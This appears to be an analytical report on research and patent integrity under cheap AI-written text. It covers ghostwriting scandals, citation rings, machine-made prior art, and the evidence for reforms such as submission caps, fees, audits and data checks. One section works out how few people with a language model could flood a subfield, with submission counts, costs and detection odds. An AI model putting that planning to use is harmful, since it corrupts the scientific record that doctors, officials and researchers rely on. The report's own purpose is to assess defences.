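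Authors of both papers stand by them. David Kirkland, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, says Monsanto did not ghostwrite it. But a US Environmental Protection Agency memo identified Monsanto as its ghostwriter, according to SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), which summarises a Mother Jones investigation. The agency had known this for nearly a decade and kept relying on the paper without telling the public. It told The New Lede that its new assessment would not use the retracted 2000 review (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

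Lawsuits exposed the campaigns for hormone therapy, Vioxx and glyphosate, so there are probably others that nobody has sued over. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor, told AFP that the literature probably contains many such papers but that they are very hard to find without digging deep into court cases.

### Citation rings

A group can also make its work look more important than it is by trading citations. If ten researchers each publish four papers a year, and every paper cites two papers by each of the other nine, each researcher gains 72 citations a year. Each paper carries 18 of these citations, which a referee could easily overlook in a list of 60. All the references are real, so a search for invented ones, like ICLR's, would not detect the scheme.

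In 2014 the publisher Sage retracted 60 papers from the *Journal of Vibration and Control* over what it called a peer review and citation ring. Participants had used false identities in the journal's submission system to review papers. Sage's investigation took 14 months.

Most citation rings probably exist to raise their members' citation counts. A ring steers a field only if its members also push the same claim, since readers may take a heavily cited claim as settled. Outsiders can look for rings in public citation data, but researchers in a small specialty also cite one another heavily, for good reasons. Shared software can produce a similar pattern, as it may have in the health-data papers that cited Peter Degen's team.

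### What a tenth of a subfield would take

Wyeth's campaign needed a budget and a staff of writers. With a language model, a much smaller group could now try to fill a subfield with its own papers.

Suppose a subfield publishes 500 papers a year and a group adds x more. The group's share is x ÷ (500 + x), which reaches a tenth when x is about 56. If journals accept 30% of submissions, the group needs to submit about 187 papers to reach that share.

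| Share of the subfield | Extra papers | Submissions at 30% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 90 |
| 10% | 56 | 187 |
| 20% | 125 | 417 |
| One third | 250 | 834 |

The group could send rejected manuscripts to other journals, so it would need to write fewer than 187. If it tried each manuscript at up to three journals, about 66% would be accepted somewhere, and 86 manuscripts would be enough. At DesignWrite's starting price of $20,000 each, they would cost $1.7 million. At four hours each, as in Maupin and colleagues' chatbot test, they would take one person about two months.

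The 187 submissions would be hard to spot. Spread over ten journals, they would come to fewer than 19 a year at each. If each went to three referees, they would require 561 reports, and no referee would have reason to connect them.

The group would still need about 29 academics to sign the papers, at three manuscripts each, and all of them would be potential witnesses. It could instead invent authors or buy places in journals through a broker, but that would expose it to the checks on identity and reviewer activity that caught many paper mill products.

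A campaign that produces a tenth of the papers may have more or less than a tenth of the influence. The glyphosate review was a single article, and many ordinary papers attract few readers. Experts who pool trial results give more weight to larger trials, so twenty reviews of the same trial would add nothing to their estimate. The extra papers would do more to mislead a busy doctor or official who counts the articles on each side, or a chatbot whose answers reflect that count.

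Nobody appears to have publicly documented an AI-run campaign of this kind, but that is weak evidence that none exists. The Wyeth documents took 12 years to become public and the emails about the glyphosate review took 17, while ChatGPT has been available for only four. A campaign run by a few people with a language model would also leave fewer emails between companies, writers and academics for a court to find, though the model's logs might survive.

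### Narrowing without a plan

AI use may also steer research when nobody intends it to. Hao and colleagues studied natural-science papers from three periods, dominated in turn by machine learning, deep learning and language models. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), they report that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics that scientists studied collectively shrank by about 5%.

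A likely explanation is that AI works best where large datasets already exist, so researchers who use it gather around those datasets. The formulaic health-survey papers are an extreme case. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI may make it easier to search close to what a field already knows while discouraging more distant searches, and describes the net effect on creativity as unclear.

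Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. The method also misses AI use that a paper does not mention, which probably includes much recent chatbot use in writing.

A 5% narrowing is modest, but it makes coordinated campaigns harder for editors to recognise. Fifteen similar manuscripts submitted to a journal in a year may come from a coordinated group or from strangers who used the same dataset and model. AI reviewers tend to raise the same points as one another, so they could narrow a field further if journals relied on them to choose papers.

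### Machine-made prior art

A campaign in the patent system can involve publishing ideas so that nobody else can patent them. Companies have long done this with inventions they did not want to patent themselves. *All Prior Art*, a project by the artist and engineer Alexander Reben, automates this with software that recombines text from American patents and published applications and posts the results. Reben is targeting patent trolls, who patent trivial ideas to demand money from companies that make things.

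The project had posted 4.2 million texts when Quartz covered it in *A clever algorithm generating millions of random ideas is turning the tables*. Holland & Knight (2022), a law firm, put the total at more than 570 million. Spending 30 seconds on each would take about 4.75 million hours, more than a quarter of the yearly working time of all 9,500 American patent examiners. In practice, examiners would see only the texts that a search returned.

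Holland & Knight argues that the texts meet the legal requirements for prior art. American law does not require a human author, but an earlier text can defeat a claim as not new only if it enables a skilled person to make the invention without unreasonable experimentation. Otherwise, publishing the idea of a battery that charges in one second, with no usable instructions, would deny a patent to the first person who worked out how to build one.

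Most of Reben's texts would fail this test, since he expects most of the inventions to be nonsensical. However, a text that does not enable the whole invention can still count towards obviousness for whatever it teaches. Examiners may also presume that a publication is enabling, so the applicant has to show that it isn't. A clear sentence may be enough to enable a simple mechanical device. If a machine-made text describes a folding bicycle hinge with a particular shape of latch, for example, a competent designer could probably build it.

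Examiners may never find such a text. Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told NPR in *Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits?* (2016) that examiners tend to search narrow sources such as technical journals. The titles of Reben's texts are also strings of digits and letters that don't indicate the subject. The texts would be more useful in court, where a company fighting a patent has the money and motive to search further, but the company would have to show that interested specialists could reasonably have found the text at the time.

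Better models would remove much of this protection. A language model can write a coherent description of a working latch, with dimensions and materials, and could produce thousands of variations. A company could publish them to keep rivals from patenting improvements to a product whose market it already dominates, though it would eventually lose the chance to patent them itself.

On 30 April 2024 the US patent office asked the public 15 questions about how AI affects prior art, the knowledge that examiners should expect of a skilled person, and decisions on patentability, according to WilmerHale's *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding AI's Impact* (2024). The office asked whether prior art must have a human author and whether it should treat AI-generated texts differently, according to Jones Day's *USPTO Announces Request for Comments* (2024). It also asked whether large numbers of such texts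 could make patents harder to get, according to CDO Magazine's *USPTO Examines AI's Impact on Intellectual Property, Calls for Comments*. The last question was whether Congress should amend patent law.

The Intellectual Property Owners Association was among those who replied. Its letter, *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024), lists people from IBM, Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson. Companies like these could lose patents to machine-made prior art but could also use it against competitors.

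Excluding AI-generated texts from prior art would create two problems. Examiners would have to determine whether AI wrote each document, which AI-text detectors cannot do reliably enough to decide a legal right. Someone could also patent a hinge that any designer could already have built from a published AI-generated description. The enablement test avoids both problems because it depends on what a text teaches, but examiners would have to apply it to far more documents.

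## Limits, fees and checks: which reforms have evidence behind them

### arXiv's limit

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Since 1 October 2026 it has let each person submit at most two new papers per calendar month, in every subject. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

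Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts their number at about 300, which works out to roughly 135 papers per moderator in September. There were also almost 9,000 support tickets that month. Most of the growth is recent. Submissions rose only 14.3% in 2025, to 284,486, according to Achim, but September's total was about 70% above the 2025 monthly average. Growth also varies by field. Submissions to the AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit. In economics, the blogger paulgp found that growth had picked up far less than talk of a flood suggests.

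arXiv had already tightened its rules three times in a year, as Gault (2026) recounts. It stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit unchecked AI output. The evidence for a ban must be "incontrovertible", in the words of arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted by CERN Courier (2026). References to papers that don't exist would qualify. Submissions kept rising.

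The new cap of two submissions a month applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors. A paper still counts if moderators reject it, but not if the author withdraws it before arXiv announces it. Nobody may have more than three submissions in progress at once. Four people who write everything together can therefore post eight papers a month by taking turns. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi points out that arXiv's guidance tells co-authors to coordinate. A paper mill could rotate submitters in the same way.

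In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. Doubling in two years would take growth of only about 2.8% a month, so growth shows no sign of slowing.

One month of data without a comparison group isn't enough to tell what would have happened without the cap. The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers a month. If 1,000 people had each been submitting six, limiting them to two would remove 4,000 papers, about a tenth of September's total, provided no co-author submitted the papers instead. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors take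 up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. A better test of the cap would be whether moderators now reject fewer papers and clear the others sooner.

Avasthi thinks the limit hurts the wrong people: the laboratory that finishes three papers together after two years' work, the student posting thesis chapters, and anyone facing a conference deadline. Avasthi argues that if a small group causes the problem, arXiv should restrict that group. Boboris explains that this has become harder because moderators used to limit individuals who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, and AI has made it unclear how much that is. For most researchers, the limit means a delay of a few weeks. It affects people who work alone more, because they have no co-author to submit for them.

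### Caps that count every author

The *American Journal of Political Science* began applying a submission cap to co-authors in November 2026. Submissions had risen 19% in a year, and one scholar had sent six manuscripts in four months. *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) limits each person to three submissions in any 12 months, including co-authored ones, and bars a paper if any of its authors has reached the limit. Each person can ask for one exception a year.

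The cap affects laboratory directors most, because their names go on everything the laboratory produces. The editors reply that they know of nobody who has recently published more than three articles in the journal in a year, so the cap should exclude almost nothing it would have published.

Other venues have set different caps. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists several, including eight new submissions per author in 24 months at *The Accounting Review*. *California Management Review* found its caps insufficient and added a submission fee in September 2026.

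A cap also makes authors choose, and Lawford shows why that could matter more as drafts get cheaper. Suppose an author has M drafts, the cap allows K, and the drafts' quality varies evenly between 0 and 1. If the author submits the best K, their average quality is 1 − (K + 1) ÷ 2(M + 1). With a cap of two:

| Drafts per author | Papers to review without a cap | Average quality | Papers to review with the cap | Average quality |
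|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.97 |

The result depends on authors knowing which of their drafts are best. Lawford cites two studies on this. In one, authors at a computer science conference typically expected a 70% chance of acceptance when the true rate was about 25%. In the other, authors' rankings of their own ICML papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. A cap only requires authors to rank their drafts, so their overconfidence about acceptance does not matter.

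However, in the model, each paper has one author and each author has one identity. A paper mill's customers are different people who may each buy only one paper, so a cap on submissions per person would hardly affect them.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes keeping submission open but reducing the time spent on review. Each submission would supply one peer, as in reciprocal review. Peers would sort short summaries in batches of ten, and only the highest-placed papers would get three full reviews. Sorting a batch takes about an hour, and a full review takes about two. If 20 peers sorted each summary, 1,000 papers would need 2,000 hours of sorting. If 300 of those papers went on to full review, they would need another 1,800 hours. The total would be 3,800 hours, compared with 6,000 for giving every paper three full reviews.

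The evidence so far comes from a simulation in which a summary reveals a paper's quality as well as the full text does, but real authors could have a chatbot write an excellent summary of an unsound paper.

### Why cheaper research could mean less checked knowledge

Achim's economic model addresses a problem that caps do not, which is that researchers know how good their own work is but the editor does not. The editor sees only a submission's scope, meaning costly features such as the number of experiments or the range of evidence, and announces in advance how closely reviewers will examine papers of each scope. The model defines verified knowledge as the scientific value that this examination establishes.

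Weaker researchers benefit from being mistaken for stronger ones, so the editor has to require enough work that imitation isn't worth the effort. Suppose passing as a strong researcher is worth 6 units of effort to a weak one, and each experiment takes 2 units. Requiring three experiments removes the incentive. If AI reduces the effort per experiment to 0.5 units, the editor has to require 12. If reviewers need an hour per experiment, 1,200 reviewer hours then cover 100 strong papers instead of 400.

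As research becomes even easier to produce, the reviewer time needed eventually exceeds any fixed supply. The editor must then give strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more, or treat both alike. Reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers and verify less. Achim assumes that they volunteer according to how much science their time will produce, so some stop reviewing, which reduces verified knowledge further. Past some threshold, making research easier to produce can therefore reduce verified knowledge, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

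This result depends mostly on quality being hidden from the editor. If the editor could see quality directly, the same technical progress would never reduce verified knowledge. Achim also assumes that checking takes ever more time as scope grows, so software that checked experiments quickly would weaken the conclusion. Better preliminary screening would also weaken it.

The evidence supports some steps of Achim's argument. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose no longer indicates a good paper, which fits the idea that AI makes imitation easier. There is less evidence that reviewers are withdrawing, since researchers on ScholarOne accept about as many reviews as in 2018. Nobody has measured where the threshold lies. Achim also leaves out people who want a publication and don't care whether anyone verifies it, and they would make matters worse. But AI also saves researchers time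 in producing work, so society could still benefit overall, even with less verified knowledge.

### The cycle of volume and error

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a cycle in which more submissions overload reviewers, who then make more mistakes. These mistakes give weak papers a better chance of acceptance, so researchers submit more of them.

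Suppose an acceptance is worth 100 hours of work to an author, and preparing a submission takes five. Submitting is then worthwhile if the chance of acceptance exceeds 5%. Careful reviewers accept a particular weak paper 2% of the time, so its author doesn't submit it. If reviewers become overloaded and the chance rises to 8%, the author submits, which adds to the overload. AI can start this cycle without any change in reviewing. If it cuts preparation to one hour, submitting is worthwhile at any chance above 1%, so the author submits the weak paper even when reviewers are careful.

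Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) show in *One Prompt, One Paper* that a well-set journal fee can prevent the losses from an AI-driven flood of submissions. In their example, a fee worth four hours of the author's time brings the total cost back to five hours and the threshold back to 5%. The fee also raises money that could pay reviewers, whereas the four hours of extra writing it replaces helped nobody.

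*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) uses review data from ICLR to model how error varies with reviewer load. It multiplies normal error by w^β, where w is the share of submissions that reach reviewers and β measures how sharply error responds to load. If β were 0.5, keeping half the submissions away from reviewers would cut error by about 29%.

The cycle is not inevitable. NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, but the conference also recruited many more reviewers, and its two parallel committees disagreed about as much in 2021 as in 2014.

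A cap on submissions would slow the cycle Bergstrom and Gross describe, because fewer papers would arrive. It would do little for the problem Achim describes, which is the difficulty of telling good papers from weak ones and remains even if the number of papers is constant. Fees may help with that problem. In a version of Achim's model with two types of researcher, a fee that varies with a paper's scope can restore the outcome the editor would achieve by seeing quality directly, once papers are easy enough to produce.

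### Submission fees

Leading finance journals have long charged authors to submit papers. According to *The Revenue of Finance Journals* (2025), the *Journal of Financial Economics* raised its fee from $750 to $850 in 2023, and the *Journal of Finance* raised its fee from $250 to $462 in 2022. These journals still receive plenty of papers, but this does not show what would happen if a free journal began to charge.

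The best measurements come from patents. *On the Price Elasticity of Demand for Patents* (de Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, 2012) estimates, from fees at the European, American and Japanese offices since 1980, that a 10% rise in fees reduces applications by about 3%. If that held for large changes, an office would have to multiply its fees by about 2.6 to cancel a 33% surge in applications. Applicants may respond more strongly now, because AI reduces the cost of drafting and so makes official fees a larger share of the total cost.

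Fees are hardest on people with small budgets. In one case of Lawford's model, half the authors feel a given fee twice as strongly as the rest, perhaps because they pay it from their own salaries, and the journal aims for an average of two papers per author. Once every author has eight or more drafts, the fee that achieves this average drives out the poorer half completely, and each of the richer authors submits four papers. A cap of two papers each would give everyone the same access and, in this case, better papers on average.

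The usual way to protect honest applicants is to waive fees for poorer countries or people without grants, but fraudsters can exploit discounts, as the American patent office has found. Journals could also refund the fee to authors whose papers pass initial screening. Fees would do little against paper mills, whose customers already pay both the mill and the publisher. A fee at one journal would not necessarily save reviewers' time overall, either. Lawford cites work by Fourie, who concludes that fees reduce the total demand for reviewers only if some authors try fewer journals before giving up.

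### Identity checks

A journal can confirm that an author controls an institutional email account, look up the author's publication record or ask for official identification. It can do the same for reviewers and guest editors, which would have stopped the impostors at Hindawi. Submission caps also depend on identity checks, since someone with five accounts could submit five times the limit. The *American Journal of Political Science* forbids duplicate profiles and requires authors to declare that they are within the limit.

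Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of these reforms. arXiv's endorsement rule is the largest recent experiment, and eight months after it began, monthly submissions reached a record. But the rule applies only to new authors and may have kept out some papers that nobody counted.

The clearest warning comes from patents in China, where agencies paid about $7 per fabricated application for Xu's stolen company documents. A check that criminals can defeat for so little will stop only casual cheating. Strict checks also make life harder for independent researchers and people at institutions without reliable email systems. Endorsement gives them another way in, but it favours people with connections, and a broker could sell endorsements as easily as authorship.

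Identity checks take no reviewer time, and an editor can prove that an identity is false. They also make penalties possible, because a ban only works against a real person.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, researchers send the journal their question and methods before they collect the data. If the journal accepts the plan after peer review, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. They then have less reason to run 20 tests and report only the one that worked.

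*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. For *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model* (Soderberg, Errington and colleagues, 2021), 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers. The registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. The difference was largest for rigour of method, at about one point on a scale from −4 to 4, and very small for novelty.

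Neither study assigned authors to a format at random. Careful researchers may prefer registered reports, and people may use them for riskier hypotheses, which would fail more often in any format. Neither explanation seems enough to account for the whole gap between 44% and 96%, since almost nobody's hypotheses are right 96% of the time.

Registered reports do not reduce referees' work, because referees read the plan and later the results. They also suit new experiments better than public datasets such as NHANES, where an author can try a comparison before registering it. Some journals ask authors what they have already seen of the data, but cannot verify their answers.

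### Data and code checks

A journal can require authors to supply their data and code, and have someone run the code to check whether it reproduces the published numbers. *Management Science*, a business research journal, introduced a disclosure policy in 2019. In *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), more than 700 researchers tried to reproduce nearly 500 of the journal's articles from before and after the change.

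Before the policy, 12% of articles came with materials, and the researchers could largely reproduce 55% of those, or about 7% of all articles. Under the policy, they could largely reproduce 68% of all articles. Most of the rest could not be reproduced because the data were private or the software was unavailable. When reviewers had everything they needed, they could largely reproduce more than 95% of articles.

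Someone has to run the code, because archiving it is little evidence that it works. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 files from a public archive, and 74% failed on the first attempt.

Asking for raw data can expose fakes, though reproducing a number does not show that the data are real. Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021). Carlisle found false data in 44% of the 153 trials that came with patient-level spreadsheets and in 2% of the 373 that did not. The journal did not choose at random which authors to ask for data, so the true share of false trials was probably well below 44%, but Carlisle could detect very little from the manuscripts alone.

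Asking for raw data can be enough to stop a manuscript before review. *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) describes 41 such requests by Miyakawa, the editor of *Molecular Brain*. Authors withdrew 21 of the manuscripts, and Miyakawa rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient, so referees spent no time on 40 of the 41. Some of those 40 may have been based on real data that their authors could not share or had not kept properly.

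Private data are the usual obstacle. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, though a trusted third party could run the code inside the hospital. The more serious long-term problem is that language models can fabricate a consistent spreadsheet with plausible errors. A file that comes directly from an instrument, a registry or a data provider is harder to fake than one the author supplies. Avasthi proposes faster handling for submissions that include such a record, arguing that honest researchers create one anyway.

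Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, suggests that papers include a diagram linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer or a program could then check one link at a time instead of reconstructing the argument from prose. Ma has built a prototype, but no journal has tested whether it saves time.

### Random audits and replication

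A journal that can't check every paper could check a random few thoroughly and punish fraud severely. If a fake paper is worth b to its author, an audit always exposes it, and the penalty is F, then authors lose on average by faking when the chance of an audit exceeds b ÷ (b + F). With a penalty nine times the benefit, that threshold is 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes a penalty 99 times the benefit.

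Audits need not cost much. Elsevier published 795,000 articles from its 2025 submissions, so auditing 1% of them would mean checking 7,950. At ten hours each, that would take about 44 full-time staff, fewer than some large publishers already employ on research integrity.

The best trial of audits comes from road building. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) told randomly chosen villages, out of about 600 in Indonesia, that government auditors would certainly check their road projects, instead of the usual 4% chance. Missing spending fell by eight percentage points. But villages had fixed projects and officials who could face consequences. A ban would mean little to one-time paper mill customers, so the penalty would have to come from their employer or fall on the editor who accepted the paper.

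In science, the evidence that audits find problems is stronger than the evidence that they deter them. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reran the analyses in 110 economics and political science papers. They reproduced more than 85% of them but found coding errors in about a quarter. Repeating whole experiments finds more problems. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies and got a significant result in 36%, compared with 97% of the original studies. That project took hundreds of researchers several years, so journals could realistically require replication only for very important findings.

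Auditors also need to publish what they find. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 57 published clinical trials in which government inspectors had found serious problems. Only three of the 78 resulting articles mentioned the problems.

### Prior art from the public

An examiner with a few hours per application may miss a document that a specialist would remember. The Peer-to-Patent pilot, which New York Law School ran with the US patent office from 2007, posted applications online with their owners' consent and invited volunteers to find earlier inventions. According to the project's first anniversary report, about 2,000 people signed up in the first year and submitted 173 documents on 40 applications. Examiners used some of these documents to reject claims in nine of the first 23 applications they decided.

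Nine out of 23 is a high rate for finding documents that examiners might otherwise have missed, but the sample was small and consisted mostly of software applications from companies that had volunteered. Some 2,000 people covered only 40 applications, which is not a practical ratio for an office that receives 475,000 a year. Volunteer reviewers also tend to choose inventions that interest or annoy them, and few people would research a minor variation on an existing product.

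Since 2012, American law has let anyone submit documents to challenge a published patent application. Competitors have the expertise and a strong motive to do so, but they often save their best evidence for court, because a document is less effective against a patent if the examiner has already considered it and allowed the claims. Public submissions are therefore most useful for the few applications that threaten a whole industry. For ordinary applications, AI now does much of the searching that volunteers used to do.

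### Fewer rewards for counting papers

None of the measures above changes people's reasons to submit. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, compared countries' submissions to the journal *Science* as governments and universities changed how they rewarded publication. Cash bonuses were associated with 46% more submissions, and so more work for editors and reviewers, but no more acceptances.

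The business-school data from Gartenberg and colleagues also support this conclusion, as does the drop in Chinese companies' foreign patent filings after the government cancelled subsidies. None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial, but it covers different countries, periods and kinds of submission.

Some incentives seem to produce good research. In the same *Science* data, countries that tied careers to publication got more papers accepted. A university that stops counting papers may also fall back on reputation and personal connections, which are unfair in other ways. A compromise is to count fewer papers and read them. Since 2010 the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, has limited applicants to a handful of publications on their CVs, which removes much of the benefit of publishing many more.

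Reform is slow because no single institution gains much by going first. A hospital that stops requiring its staff to publish papers saves reviewing time for journals around the world, but it has to find another way to choose whom to promote. China's nine-department order on patents avoided this problem by changing the rules for everyone at once.

### Ranking the reforms

The table below ranks the reforms by how directly they have been tested on research or patents, and by how large and consistent the effects are. The last column covers the case where most machine-written submissions are competent and correct.

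| Reform | Best evidence | When machine-written submissions are good |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code checks | Before-and-after study of nearly 500 articles, plus editors' requests for raw data | Still work, if the data come from a source the author does not control |
| Registered reports | Two comparisons with ordinary papers, both with large effects | Still work for new experiments, but add reviewing |
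| Fewer rewards for counting | Several observational studies that agree | Still work, and reduce trivial papers too |
| Submission fees | Decades of patent data, but only models for journals that were free | Still limit volume, but favour the rich |
| Random audits | A strong trial outside science | Still work, because the cost doesn't depend on volume |
| Public prior-art submissions | 23 decided applications in a volunteer pilot | Still work for a few important patents |
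| Author caps | One month of totals at arXiv | Limit volume, but also delay good work |
| Identity checks | Case histories, and no measured effect | Still expose impostors, but say nothing about quality |

Author caps rank low because they are new, and the evidence could change quickly as journals publish results. Data checks could rank lower if fabricated datasets improve as fast as fabricated images have.

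AI-text detection is not in the table because it loses its purpose once machine-written papers are good. Data checks, registered reports and audits work whoever or whatever wrote the paper, because they test the claim and how the author arrived at it. In mathematics, machine-checked proof does this best.

Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, because paper mills can keep using cheap, unreliable models and because one improvement in writing produces thousands of extra papers, each of which needs its own check. The second reason looks weaker now that AAAI's system has reviewed a whole conference's papers in less than a day. But no model can establish from the manuscript alone that an experiment took place, so journals that want to use AI to check more papers will need authors, laboratories and data providers to supply records that the software can check against.
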